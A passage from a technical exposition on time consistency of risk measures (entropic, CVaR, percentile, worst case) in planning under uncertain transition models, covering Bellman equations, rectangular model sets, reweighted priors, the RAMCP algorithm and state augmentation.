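A negative $\beta$ expresses caution because the exponential then gives low returns a large weight. As $\beta$ approaches 0 the measure approaches the expectation, and as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst case. Kupper and Schachermayer proved the main theorem in 2009, that the entropic measure is the only law-invariant, recursive measure that satisfies a technical condition called relevance, as reported in *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016). According to Benyamine and colleagues, relevance excludes measures that are insensitive to the lowest possible return, such as the best case. For finite $\beta$ other than 0 the entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so the only coherent measures that remain are the expectation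 and the worst case.

Bets with a single prize show why the coherent list is so short. Let $f(p)$ be the value of a bet that pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Suppose that the agent must win two rounds to get the prize, the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. After a win in the first round the bet is worth $f(q)$, so by recursivity and positive homogeneity it is worth $f(p)f(q)$ at the start. Only the overall chance $pq$ matters to a law-invariant measure, which gives

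$$f(pq)=f(p)\,f(q).$$

Now suppose that winning either round is enough. By the same reasoning, with translation invariance added,

$$1-f(p+q-pq)=\big(1-f(p)\big)\big(1-f(q)\big).$$

The first equation makes $f(p)$ a power of $p$, and the second makes $1-f(p)$ a power of $1-p$. Apart from two extremes, both hold only if $f(p)=p$. One extreme is the worst case, where the bet is worth 0 unless the prize is certain. The other is the best case, which is not concave, where the bet is worth 1 unless the prize is impossible. A lottery with more outcomes is a sequence of two-way splits, so these values determine its value too.

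CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.5 fails the first equation because $f(0.8)$ is 0.6, but $f(0.64)$ is 0.28 instead of the required 0.36. The percentile criterion with a tail fraction of 0.05 also fails it. This criterion gives full value to a prize won with probability 0.96, but no value to a prize that requires two such wins in a row, which happen with probability 0.92.

Dropping the requirement of positive homogeneity admits one more family of criteria, the entropic measures. Recursivity lets the agent swap any part of a lottery for a sure amount of equal value. This is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and together with continuity it implies that the agent ranks returns by the expectation of some utility function $u$. Translation invariance requires that a sure gain not change the agent's attitude to any bet, which only linear and exponential $u$ satisfy. Linear $u$ gives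 the expectation, and exponential $u$ gives the entropic measure.

The entropic measure avoids the reversal for the same reason as the expectation. The quantity inside its logarithm, $E[e^{\beta G}]$, is a sum over branches, so the branches do not share a fixed tail probability, and an improvement in one counts the same regardless of the outcomes in the others. In the three-model example, an entropic agent with $\beta=-0.5$ plans to take the risk and still takes it after the warning, while one with $\beta=-1$ refuses both times.

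Discounting by a factor $\gamma$ per step complicates this a little, because the entropic measure is less cautious about smaller stakes: $\rho_\beta(\gamma G)=\gamma\,\rho_{\gamma\beta}(G)$. An agent that restarts its discounting at each step and keeps the same $\beta$ is therefore more cautious later than it planned to be. It stays consistent if it multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma$ at every step, which requires it to keep track of time.

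All these results assume that the agent keeps using the same measure. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, restate the coherent version and then relax that assumption. They start from any plan that no alternative beats outright, meaning that at every stage the plan's immediate cost is no higher than the alternative's in some possible next states. They measure each alternative's excess cost in only those states and take the largest measurement as the new criterion. The original plan then scores zero at every stage, and no alternative can do better. The plan is consistent under these criteria, but an agent could not have used them to choose it, because they are defined in terms of the plan. The classical theorems are informative because they restrict the later criteria, since consistency is easy to obtain without such restrictions.

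### The theorem for uncertain transition models

Benyamine and colleagues ask when the values of a model-only criterion satisfy a Bellman equation on the bare state, meaning the physical state without the history or the posterior. For a plan $\pi$ that chooses actions by the current state alone, the equation is

$$v(s)=\rho\Big(\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\Big),$$

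where $P$ is the random transition function, $r$ the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The value of a state must equal the risk-adjusted value of one more step followed by the values of the next states. A second version of the equation takes the best action in every state and concerns the optimal values.

A criterion passes if its equation holds in every finite decision process that meets two conditions. The uncertain transition probabilities of different states must be independent, so that evidence about one state gives no information about another. The set of possible models must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible models is also possible. These restrictions make the test easier to pass, and without them even the worst case would fail. The theorem also requires the measure to be law-invariant and not to give every return the same value. It has two versions, one for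 monotone measures and one for continuous ones. A measure is continuous if a small average shift in the quantiles of the return changes the measure's value only slightly. The worst case is not continuous, because a disaster with a tiny probability can change it by any amount.

| Assumption on the measure | One fixed, unknown model | A model redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Worst case and best case | Worst case, best case and expectation |
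| Continuous | None | Expectation |

The same list of criteria applies to evaluating a given plan and to finding the best one. Allowing the recursion to use a different measure from the objective adds no criteria to the list, because Benyamine and colleagues prove that the two measures would have to coincide.

The proof starts from a process with seven states and a single action. From the start, the process moves left with an unknown probability $Z$ and right otherwise. On each side there is a further gamble with unknown odds, and the rewards are set so that the expected return is $X$ on the left and $Y$ on the right. The three unknowns are independent. The true value at the start applies $\rho$ to the whole mixture, whereas the Bellman equation first replaces $X$ and $Y$ by their values, so the equation requires

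$$\rho\big(\gamma(ZX+(1-Z)Y)\big)=\rho\big(\gamma(Z\rho(X)+(1-Z)\rho(Y))\big).$$

If all three are known constants, this forces $\rho$ to value a sure amount at that amount. If only $Z$ is known, it implies positive homogeneity and additivity for independent quantities, $\rho(X+Y)=\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$. The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous. CVaR and the percentile value are not additive for independent quantities, because such quantities are seldom low together. For example, with a tail fraction of 0.25 and two independent quantities that are each uniform between 0 and 1, the percentile value is 0.25 for each quantity but about 0.71 for their sum, and the CVaR is 0.125 for each but about 0.47 for the sum.

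For monotone measures, the next step uses a representation theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. Under this theorem, every monotone measure that is additive for independent quantities is a weighted average of entropic measures with different values of $\beta$, including $\beta = \pm\infty$. The theorem covers quantities whose possible values have gaps, but the convexity assumption excludes them. To apply the theorem anyway, Benyamine and colleagues add independent uniform noise to fill the gaps and then subtract the measure's value for the noise.

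Multiplying all returns by $\lambda$ has the same effect as replacing each $\beta$ by $\lambda\beta$, so positive homogeneity requires the weights to stay the same when every $\beta$ is multiplied by $\lambda$. Any weight on finite values other than 0 would then be repeated over infinitely many separate ranges of $\beta$, making the total weight infinite. The weights can therefore only be on 0 and $\pm\infty$, so $\rho$ is a weighted average of the mean, the minimum and the maximum.

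Criteria that mix the mean, minimum and maximum fail a last condition. Setting $Y=0$ in the equation for the seven-state process gives $\rho(ZX)=\rho(Z)\rho(X)$ for independent non-negative $Z$ and $X$. If $\rho$ is half the mean plus half the minimum, a quantity uniform between 0 and 1 has value 1/4, so the product of two independent ones should have value 1/16. But the product has mean 1/4 and minimum 0, so its value is 1/8. Working through general intervals, Benyamine and colleagues find that all the weight must lie on only one of the mean, minimum and maximum.

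The proof of the continuous version does not need these tools. By additivity and homogeneity, the average of $n$ independent copies of $X$ has the same value as $X$. As $n$ grows, this average approaches the mean by the law of large numbers, so a continuous measure must assign $X$ the same value as its mean.

If a criterion passes, some plan that depends only on the current state is optimal among all plans, including those that use the whole history. An agent using that criterion therefore loses nothing by ignoring the evidence it collects about the model, and it has no reason to give up reward to collect more. This is strange when the model is fixed but unknown, because learning ought to help, and it suggests that the theorem tests something other than whether the agent keeps to its plan.

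### A missing Bellman equation and an abandoned plan

The expectation drops out for a fixed model because of the two-state process from the first section, which survives each step with an unknown probability $X$, uniform between 0 and 1. For a given $X$ the expected return is $1/(1-X/2)$, and averaging over $X$ gives

$$E\Big[\frac{1}{1-X/2}\Big]=2\ln 2\approx 1.386.$$

The right-hand side of the bare-state equation is only $1+\tfrac12\ln 2$, about 1.347, so the equation fails. There is no reversal, however, because the process has only one action and the agent has no choice to reconsider. The same is true of the seven-state process in the proof. Both examples show that one number per physical state is not enough to compute the value of a plan.

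The expectation passes once the posterior joins the state. One survival changes the density of $X$ from 1 to $2x$, and the expected return from that point on is $8\ln 2-4$, about 1.545. The calculation now balances exactly:

$$1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,(8\ln2-4)=2\ln 2 .$$

The equation also holds at every later step. After $k$ survivals the probability of another is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, and the equation balances when we use the value for that count. The same is true when the agent has choices, because expected return is a probability-weighted sum over the branches. An agent that maximises expected return under a fixed unknown model is therefore dynamically consistent, although it fails Benyamine and colleagues' test.

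Although the criterion is consistent, Benyamine and colleagues note that computing the optimal plan is NP-hard even with two equally probable models, so in practice no efficient general method is available. With a redrawn model the problem is easy, because the agent can replace the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and solve an ordinary MDP.

The two-state process also shows why the worst case avoids the reversal when the model is fixed. The least favourable value of $X$ is 0, which gives a return of 1, and $1+\tfrac12\cdot0\cdot1$ is again 1. A survival makes low values of $X$ less probable, but values arbitrarily close to 0 remain possible, so the worst case does not change. The best-case return is 2 throughout. Learning does not affect criteria that ignore probabilities, as long as the observations change only the models' probabilities and rule out no part of their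 range. The warning in the three-model example did rule out a model, but that example, with only three separate models, lies outside the class that the theorem covers.

CVaR and the percentile criterion have no Bellman equation on the state alone. Adding the posterior to the state does not prevent the reversal, since the agent in the three-model example already had the correct posterior when it changed its mind.

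### The entropic criterion with an unknown model

The entropic criterion's consistency depends on how it treats chance within each model. It is consistent when applied to the total return $G$. A Bayes-adaptive MDP has known probabilities, so the classical argument still applies. $E[e^{\beta G}]$ is a sum over histories, and the posterior after each observation gives exactly the probabilities needed to compute it.

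The model-only version first averages out chance within each model and applies the exponential afterwards:

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_m b(m)\,e^{\beta J(\pi,m)} .$$

The expected return $J(\pi,m)$ is an average over the histories that model $m$ can produce. That average is now inside the exponential, so the sum no longer splits by history.

A small example with $\beta=-1$ shows the resulting reversal. Models A and B are equally probable. The process begins with a coin toss that is fair in both, so the agent learns nothing about the model from the result. After tails, the return is 0. After heads, the agent can decline a bet, for a return of 0, or accept it, for a return of 3 in A and −1 in B.

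| Criterion | Plan to bet after heads, at the start | Bet, after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, model-only | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Entropic, total return | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Expectation | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the model-only criterion, the agent plans to bet after heads but declines once heads comes up. Before the toss, the plan's expected returns are 1.5 in A and −0.5 in B, because the coin halves both. The entropic measure penalizes risk proportionally less when stakes are small, so it values the plan above 0, the value of declining. After heads, the expected returns double to 3 and −1, and the bet's value falls below 0. Under the total-return criterion, the agent declines at both times, because that criterion applies the exponential before averaging over the coin.

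This reversal has a different cause from CVaR's. Model-only CVaR is positively homogeneous, so halving all the returns halves its value and leaves the ranking in this example unchanged. The model-only entropic criterion does not reverse when each model fixes the whole course of events, as in the three-model example, because there is then no randomness to average out and the two versions of the criterion coincide.

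### Rectangular sets of models

The same distinction matters for the worst-case criterion. It is always recursive when applied to the total return, where it is the lowest return that can occur. When applied to models, it is the lowest expected return under any of them, and it can produce a reversal, as it did in the example of the two moves from Iancu and colleagues.

What that example lacks is rectangularity. Let $\mathcal Q$ be the set of probability distributions over complete histories that a cautious agent considers, and suppose that it updates each of them by Bayes' rule after an observation. The set is rectangular if it is closed under recombination: whenever it contains two distributions, it also contains the one that takes the probabilities of the next observation from the first and the probabilities of what follows from the second, with a free choice of the second for each observation.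 The worst expectation over such a set is recursive,

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}E_Q[G]=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}E_Q\Big[\min_{Q'\in\mathcal Q}E_{Q'}[G\mid h]\Big],$$

because a minimum chosen separately in every branch is already available at the start. Epstein and Schneider studied the condition in 2003 for decisions under ambiguity, and Bielecki and colleagues note its equivalence to time consistency in that theory. The independence between states that Benyamine and colleagues assume is the corresponding condition for MDPs.

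In the example of the two moves, the set contains the distributions in which the probability of an up move is 0.4 both times or 0.6 both times, but not the one in which it is 0.4 after an up move and 0.6 after a down move. Adding the recombined distributions removes the reversal. The chance that the moves differ can then be 0.6 after either first move, so the gamble is worth −60 from the start, and the decision-maker takes the certain loss of 50 both before and after the first move. However, the decision-maker must then allow for a process in which the second move's odds are unfavourable whatever the first move was, despite believing that the odds are the same for both moves.

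CVaR is also the worst expectation over a set of distributions, those that raise no probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. This set is not rectangular, because recombination multiplies the factors and can take a probability over the limit. In the three-model example the limit is 20. One permitted distribution raises the probability of a warning from 0.1 to 1, a factor of 10. Another gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so that C is certain after a warning. Recombining the two makes C certain from the outset, which raises its probability by a factor of 100 and so exceeds the limit.

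If the set included that distribution, the risky plan would be worth −2 at the start and the agent would plan the safe action. The agent would then be consistent, but only by allowing probability 1 on a model whose prior probability is 0.01. Nested criteria, which reapply the risk measure at every step, also let distortion factors multiply in this way. In general, a rectangular set cannot limit the total distortion over all steps, which is the limit CVaR imposes.

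### Ties between optimal plans

An agent with a recursive criterion can still start with a plan it will later want to change. In the three-model example, the worst-case agent can guarantee a return of 0 whether or not it plans to waste half its return after "clear". Both plans are optimal at the start, but the wasteful one is no longer optimal once the agent sees "clear".

Pichler and colleagues prove that if a family of criteria is recursive and strictly monotone, every optimal plan stays optimal after every observation. The expectation and the entropic measure for any finite $\beta$ are strictly monotone, but the worst case and CVaR are not. Among law-invariant coherent measures applied to the total return, only the expectation guarantees that every optimal plan stays optimal.

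The gap is easy to close in practice because only some optimal plans have the problem. Pichler and colleagues show that, for a monotone criterion, choosing the best continuation separately in every branch always produces an optimal plan. Strict monotonicity is needed only for the converse, that every optimal plan arises in this way. A worst-case agent whose criterion is recursive can therefore work backwards from the last step and pick the best action after each history, even histories that do not affect its initial value. It will then keep the full return of 2 after "clear".

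## Keeping the first plan by reweighting the prior

CVaR is not recursive, but an agent can use it and still keep to its first plan. At the start, the agent finds a distribution over models under which its cautious plan has the highest expected return. It then uses that distribution as its prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected return, so the original plan remains optimal as it learns. The method suits model-only CVaR, where the imagined adversary can change only the prior.

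### A zero-sum game over the prior

In the reweighting form of CVaR, let $q(m)=\xi(m)\,b(m)$ be the prior after the adversary has applied its factors. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{q\in Q}\;\sum_m q(m)\,J(\pi,m),\qquad Q=\Big\{q:\;0\le q(m)\le \tfrac{b(m)}{\alpha},\;\sum_m q(m)=1\Big\}.$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a plan and the adversary picks a prior from $Q$. The payoff is the plan's expected return under that prior, which the agent maximizes and the adversary minimizes. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) build a planning algorithm on this game in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*. They rely on a theorem that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the lowest expectation over some closed, bounded and convex set of reweighted distributions. The same game therefore works for every coherent measure, with a different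 $Q$ for each.

In the formula the adversary chooses $q$ after seeing the plan. If it had to choose first, the agent could fit its plan to $q$ and would do at least as well. The two orders of play give the same value if the agent may randomise. With finitely many states, actions and steps there are finitely many deterministic plans $d$, and a randomised plan uses each with some probability $\sigma(d)$. The payoff is

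$$\sum_m\sum_d q(m)\,J(d,m)\,\sigma(d),$$

which is linear in $q$ when $\sigma$ is fixed and linear in $\sigma$ when $q$ is fixed. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of moves does not matter in such a game. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument for an agent facing a finite set of models and the worst prior over them. They also note that the agent need not draw a whole plan in advance, because a suitable lottery over actions after each history has the same effect.

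Let $V$ be the common value of the game, $\pi^*$ a plan that maximises CVaR, and $q^*$ a prior that the adversary would choose if it moved first. The expected return of $\pi^*$ is at least $V$ under every prior in $Q$, including $q^*$, and no plan has an expected return above $V$ under $q^*$. So $\pi^*$ maximises expected return under the reweighted prior $q^*$.

### Updating the reweighted prior

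An agent that adopts $q^*$ and maximises expected return has no reason to leave $\pi^*$ after any history that is possible under $q^*$, because expected return is dynamically consistent. Bayes' rule also gives the updated distribution a simple form. Its weights are the ordinary posterior times the adversary's original factors, rescaled to sum to one:

$$q_h(m)=\frac{\xi(m)\,b_h(m)}{\sum_{m'}\xi(m')\,b_h(m')}.$$

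The agent can therefore keep its ordinary posterior and remember one fixed number per model. A re-planning agent computes new factors after every observation.

In the three-model example with a tail fraction of 0.05, the adversary can multiply each model's probability by up to 20. Against the risky plan, it raises the probability of C to its limit of 0.2 and puts the remaining 0.8 on B, the next worst model.

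| Model | Prior | Factor | Reweighted prior | Ordinary posterior after a warning | Reweighted posterior after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under the reweighted prior, the risky plan has value $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-2)=0.4$ and the safe plan has value 0. After a warning the values are still 0.4 and 0, so the agent takes the risk as planned. The re-planning agent starts from the ordinary posterior, applies the limit of 20 again and treats C as certain. The reweighted agent is also cautious, since it doubles the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.2, but it doesn't reweight a second time.

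The reweighted prior is useful for choosing actions but is a poor forecast. It assigns probability 1 to a warning, although the agent expects one with probability 0.1. If the agent could also bet on the first observation, it would have to solve the problem again with the bet included, using its original beliefs.

A single prior is enough here because the adversary moves only once, whereas the total-return game of Rigter and colleagues requires tracking the remaining tail fraction.

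### Randomised plans and ties

If the risky action returns 3 in model B instead of 1, and nothing else changes, an agent that always takes the risk after a warning gets 2 in A, 3 in B and −2 in C. The worst cases after C now lie in A, so CVaR is $0.8\times2+0.2\times(-2)=1.2$. If the agent takes the risk with probability $p$, its expected returns are 2 in A, $3p$ in B and $-2p$ in C. CVaR is then $2p$ while B is no better than A, and $1.6-0.4p$ once B is better. It is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. The better return in B makes the agent take the risk less often because, once B is better than A, further gains in B fall outside the tail and no longer offset the losses in C.

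If the agent cannot randomise, it can secure only 1.2 when it moves first, but it gets 4/3 when the adversary has to move first. Randomising lets it secure 4/3 whoever moves first.

The reweighted prior in this variant is 2/3 on A, 2/15 on B and 1/5 on C. After a warning, the probabilities are 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so the risky action is worth $0.4\times3-0.6\times2=0$, the same as the safe one. The agent therefore has no reason to leave its plan, but also no reason to mix the actions in the right proportions. If it broke the tie by always playing safe, the CVaR of its plan would be 0, so it has to remember the mixing probability of 2/3 along with the prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same point about worst-case priors in general. With finitely many plans, two or more can tie under such a prior, and the plan with the best guarantee must then mix them.

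Randomisation helps only because a model-only criterion averages over the agent's coin flip along with all other chance inside a model. It never helps under total-return CVaR. For a fixed target $z$ in the shortfall form, a lottery between two plans scores the average of their scores, and choosing the best target for each plan separately cannot lower that average. The model-only criterion therefore calls for care when the plan will run only once. In model C, the coin flip lowers the expected loss from 2 to 4/3, but the patient or vehicle still loses either 2 or nothing.

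### Limits of the reweighted prior

The prior that supports a plan depends on the whole decision problem. Raising one return from 1 to 3 moved the weight on A from 0 to 2/3. If the return after "clear" is 0 instead of 2, and the risky action returns 1 in B as before, the safe plan is optimal. One prior that supports it is 0.8 on A and 0.2 on C, which makes C certain after a warning. These changes in returns don't alter the evidence about the models. So an agent cannot choose a cautious prior once and use it for several tasks, and it usually has to solve the planning problem to find the prior.

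The reweighted prior may give no weight to many plausible models. In the original three-model example it excludes A, so Bayes' rule does not define a posterior after "clear", and the agent can use its ordinary posterior instead.

Reweighting causes more trouble when the models overlap slightly. Suppose that "clear" also appears in B, with probability 0.01, and that the agent then chooses between an action that returns 2 in A and 0 in B and a hedge that returns 1.5 in A and 0.1 in B. After "clear", the ordinary posterior gives A a probability of 0.999. The reweighted prior still excludes A and therefore treats B as certain, so the agent hedges, giving up 0.5 in A to gain 0.1 in B. The hedge is better under the static criterion because it raises the plan's CVaR from 0.392 to 0.3928. An agent that keeps the first plan must make such choices however strong the evidence is against the models in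 which they help.

The percentile criterion has no game of this kind, because the lowest expectation over a set of priors is always concave and the percentile value is not. A fair lottery between two plans can have a lower percentile value than either plan. Suppose $\alpha=0.05$ and two models have probability 0.04 each. One plan has an expected return of −10 in the first model and 0 in all others, and another plan has −10 in the second model and 0 in all others. Each plan has a percentile value of 0, because its expected return is below 0 with probability only 0.04. A fair lottery between them has an expected return of −5 in both models, which together have probability 0.08, so its percentile value is −5.

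If the list of models is finite and the agent can choose randomised plans, an optimal percentile plan also maximises expected return under some prior. No randomised plan can have a higher expected return than the optimal plan in every model, since it would then have a higher percentile value too. The existence of the prior then follows from a standard separation argument. For CVaR, a zero-sum game provides a method of finding the prior and a limit, set by $\alpha$, on the reweighting. The separation argument provides no such limit, and no way to find the prior without first solving the percentile problem.

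### When the adversary chooses

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace such reversals to when the adversary chooses. Their agent seeks the best guaranteed expectation over a set of probability distributions. In their example, restated here with rewards, the agent predicts whether a quantity $Y$ is 0 or 1 and earns 1 if it is right. It knows that $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another quantity $X$, also 0 or 1, but knows nothing about how $X$ is related to $Y$.

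Before observing $X$, the agent's best plan is to predict 1 whatever $X$ turns out to be, which guarantees an expected reward of 2/3. After observing $X$, the agent updates every distribution in its set. Since $X$ could be related to $Y$ in any way, the probability that $Y$ is 1 could now be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can now guarantee an expected reward of at most 1/2, by tossing a coin to choose its prediction. It knows beforehand that this will happen whichever value of $X$ it sees.

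Grünwald and Halpern describe two games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie picks a distribution before anyone sees $X$, and the agent's equilibrium strategy is the plan that was best at the start. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing $X$, and the equilibrium strategy is the one that looks best after updating. The observation can hurt the agent in the second game because the bookie also learns from it. An agent that knows which game it is playing should use the same strategy before and after the observation, so on this account there is no real inconsistency.

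The plan that is best at the start is again a best response to a single distribution. In the prediction example, a suitable one makes $X$ and $Y$ independent, so that seeing $X$ leaves the probability at 2/3 and the agent goes on predicting 1. Grünwald and Halpern point out that this special distribution depends on the loss function, as the reweighted prior depends on the returns. (Economists have also designed update rules for cautious agents that preserve the first plan.)

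The reweighted agent corresponds to a bookie who chooses once from $Q$, before the observation. The re-planning agent's adversary chooses again after the observation, but from a different set than the second bookie. The second bookie can pick any prior in the original set $Q$ and update it, while the re-planning agent builds a new set around its current posterior. In the three-model example with a tail fraction of 0.5, the second bookie can pick a prior with 0.98 on A and 0.02 on C, which makes C certain after a warning, so the risky action is worth −2. The re-planning agent's adversary can only double C's posterior probability to 0.2, so the action is worth 0.4 and the agent takes it. Updating the whole set can be much more cautious than re-planning with CVaR, because the bookie can put the rest of the probability on models that the observation then rules out.

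If the model is fixed but unknown, the truth does not change when the warning arrives. This seems to favour an adversary who chooses once, but not decisively, because, as Grünwald and Halpern say, agents in most practical situations face no bookie and are only preparing for the worst. An agent can tell from the timing of the adversary's choice what each strategy protects it against, but it still has to decide which protection it wants.

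### RAMCP

Sharma and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), solves the game approximately for a finite list of models. A linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) could in principle solve it exactly, but would need a variable for every plan, and there are far too many. RAMCP instead uses fictitious play, in which the two players repeat the game, each responding to the average of the other's past choices. In zero-sum games these averages approach an equilibrium.

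The algorithm starts with the adversary's prior equal to the agent's own, and then repeats the following steps.

1. Take each model in turn and simulate every possible sequence of actions up to the planning horizon, drawing the next states from that model. Store the results in a search tree, which has a node for every history. Weight them by the adversary's current probability for the model, so that the averages in the tree match those from models drawn from the adversary's prior.
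2. For each model, note the return from the actions that currently look best, and add it to a running average. This estimates the expected return of the agent's average plan in that model.
3. Work back through the tree from the last step and recompute the value of every action. The weights accumulate over the rounds, so the result approximates the best response to the adversary's average prior.
4. Solve a small linear program for the prior in $Q$ that gives the lowest expected return, using the estimates from step 2. For CVaR this means filling the worst models up to their limits, one after another.

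When time runs out, RAMCP returns a probability distribution over actions for every history. Each action's probability reflects how often, and with what weight, it was the best response. Averaging also stabilizes the adversary's choice of prior. In one test, the linear program's solution kept jumping between extreme priors while its running average settled.

The algorithm has two versions. RAMCP-F carries out step 3 in full, and Sharma and colleagues prove that its output converges in probability to the set of optimal plans. RAMCP-I skips step 3 and adjusts the action values during the simulations. It is faster but has no convergence proof, because the adversary's prior changes while the values are still averaging over earlier rounds. Both versions build one tree for all rounds, whereas a naive method would solve a new Bayes-adaptive planning problem in each round. But the simulations try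 every action at every step, so computation grows exponentially with the horizon.

The first experiment is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown rewards. Here the agent has four arms and two pulls, and there are two possible models, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Two of the arms are tests whose reward reveals the model. The cautious test gives −0.1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, and the bold test gives 0.5 in model 1 and −0.5 in model 2. The other two arms give 1 or −1, and one averages 0.6 in model 1 and −0.6 in model 2, while the other does the reverse. A plan that starts with a test can therefore get an average reward of 0.6 from the second pull.

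| Plan | Expected return, model 1 | Expected return, model 2 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold test, then the better arm | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Cautious test, then the better arm | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Cautious test with probability 10/11, otherwise bold | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The exact optimum for these payoffs is the bold test when the tail fraction is above 11/15 (about 0.73) and the mixture in the last row when it is below. The optimum is therefore randomised over most of the range, even in a problem this small. Compared with maximising expected return, the mixture lowers the average under the original prior from 0.70 to 0.55 and raises the return in the worse model from 0.1 to 0.55. The mixture is optimal under a reweighted prior of 5/11 and 6/11, but an agent that stored only that prior would face a tie on its first pull.

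In the simulations, Sharma and colleagues ran RAMCP with tail fractions of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Smaller fractions lowered the average under the prior and improved the result in the worse model, as the exact solution suggests. The two versions converged to similar values. A variant that chose actions from the current state alone did consistently worse because it could not use what the first pull revealed. The bandit can't show whether an agent keeps to its plan, because after either test the agent knows the model and would choose the same second arm whether or not it re-planned.

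In the second experiment, an agent treats a patient whose health ranges from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. The agent chooses among three treatments, and the patient has one of 15 possible response profiles, each giving the probabilities that a treatment changes health by up to three points in either direction. The prior gives the first profile a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.054. At each step, the agent earns the patient's new health divided by 20, with a penalty of 2 for death. Sharma and colleagues planned four steps ahead with RAMCP-I, using 12,500 rounds, and repeated this 500 times for each tail fraction. They then measured expected return as the true distribution over profiles moved away from the prior, up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) of about 1.6. This is roughly the maximum divergence that an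 adversary with a tail fraction of 0.2 can cause, $\ln 5\approx1.61$.

With a fraction of 1, the plan did best when the prior was accurate but deteriorated quickly as the prior became less accurate. With 0.2, it was less sensitive to errors in the prior but had a lower return when the prior was accurate. A fraction of 0.6 gained some robustness for a small loss of return. Plans that maximised an exponential transformation of the reward did worse than the CVaR plans at every shift. The comparison favours RAMCP because it scores plans by their expected return in each model, which RAMCP optimises, while the exponential objective also penalises random variation in return within a model.

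Whether an agent using RAMCP keeps its first plan depends on how often it runs the search. In the published pseudocode, the search begins at the starting state with the original prior and returns an action rule for every history. Sharma and colleagues do not describe solving the problem again after an observation. An agent that follows these rules to the end is a committed agent. But they present RAMCP as an online planning method, and online tree-search planners commonly search again after every real step. An agent that reran RAMCP with the ordinary posterior and the same tail fraction would be a re-planning agent.

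An agent may have to search again, for instance because its first search did not look far enough ahead. It can still keep its first plan if it starts the second search from the reweighted posterior with a tail fraction of 1. The second search is then ordinary Bayes-adaptive planning for expected return. When actions tie, the agent still needs the probabilities from the first search to choose among them.

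## Keeping the first plan by enlarging the state

The reweighted prior suits model-only CVaR. When the criterion applies to the total return, an agent can keep its first plan by remembering something besides its evidence about the models, such as how much it has earned so far. Carpentier and colleagues argue more generally that inconsistency can arise because the state contains too little information, and that adding enough information restores consistency.

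The agent in Carpentier and colleagues' problem minimises an expected cost but must keep the probability of a bad final state below a fixed level, say 5 per cent. Ordinary dynamic programming would give rules that stay optimal at every later step if there were no such constraint. An agent that applies the same 5 per cent limit afresh at each step will revise its rules, much as the percentile agent does after a warning. Carpentier and colleagues call this a naive way to pose the later problems, since the agent may see the constraint differently as time passes.

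One remedy is to add the probability distribution of the physical state, as computed from the start, to what the agent remembers. Under any set of rules, this distribution changes in a known way, so the problem becomes deterministic and dynamic programming applies again. At each step, the agent chooses a rule for every state it might have reached by then, even though it can see which state it is in. In the three-model example, the agent would still give the clear branch a weight of 0.9 after seeing a warning, so it would still allow itself to use the whole 5 per cent on the warning branch.

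A state that includes a whole distribution is usually too large to compute with, as Carpentier and colleagues acknowledge. For CVaR and the percentile criterion applied to the total return, adding a single number to the state can be enough.

### The distance to a target

The shortfall form of CVaR contains a maximum over targets $z$, and the agent also maximises over plans. Two maxima can change places, so

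$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_\pi)=\max_z\Big(z-\tfrac1\alpha\,\min_\pi E\big[\max(z-G_\pi,0)\big]\Big).$$

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solve the inner problem by dynamic programming ("average value-at-risk" is another name for CVaR). They fix a target and let the agent carry the distance $d$ that it still has to cover. The distance starts at $z$, and each reward reduces it. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP without discounting, the smallest expected shortfall from any point on satisfies

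$$W_t(s,h,d)=\min_a\sum_{s'}T^+\big((s,h),a,(s',has')\big)\,W_{t+1}\big(s',has',\,d-R(s,a)\big),$$

and after the last reward it is $\max(d,0)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the new distance is $(d-R(s,a))/\gamma$, which keeps it in the units of the current step.

The recursion contains no risk measure because the agent minimises the expected final shortfall, and an expectation can be computed branch by branch. Bäuerle and Ott prove that in a known MDP some optimal plan depends on the past only through the physical state and the distance. The result extends to an unknown environment modelled as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, because all the probabilities in that MDP are known. An agent that stores its full history and the initial target can compute the distance from them, but one that keeps only the posterior or a table of counts must also store the distance.

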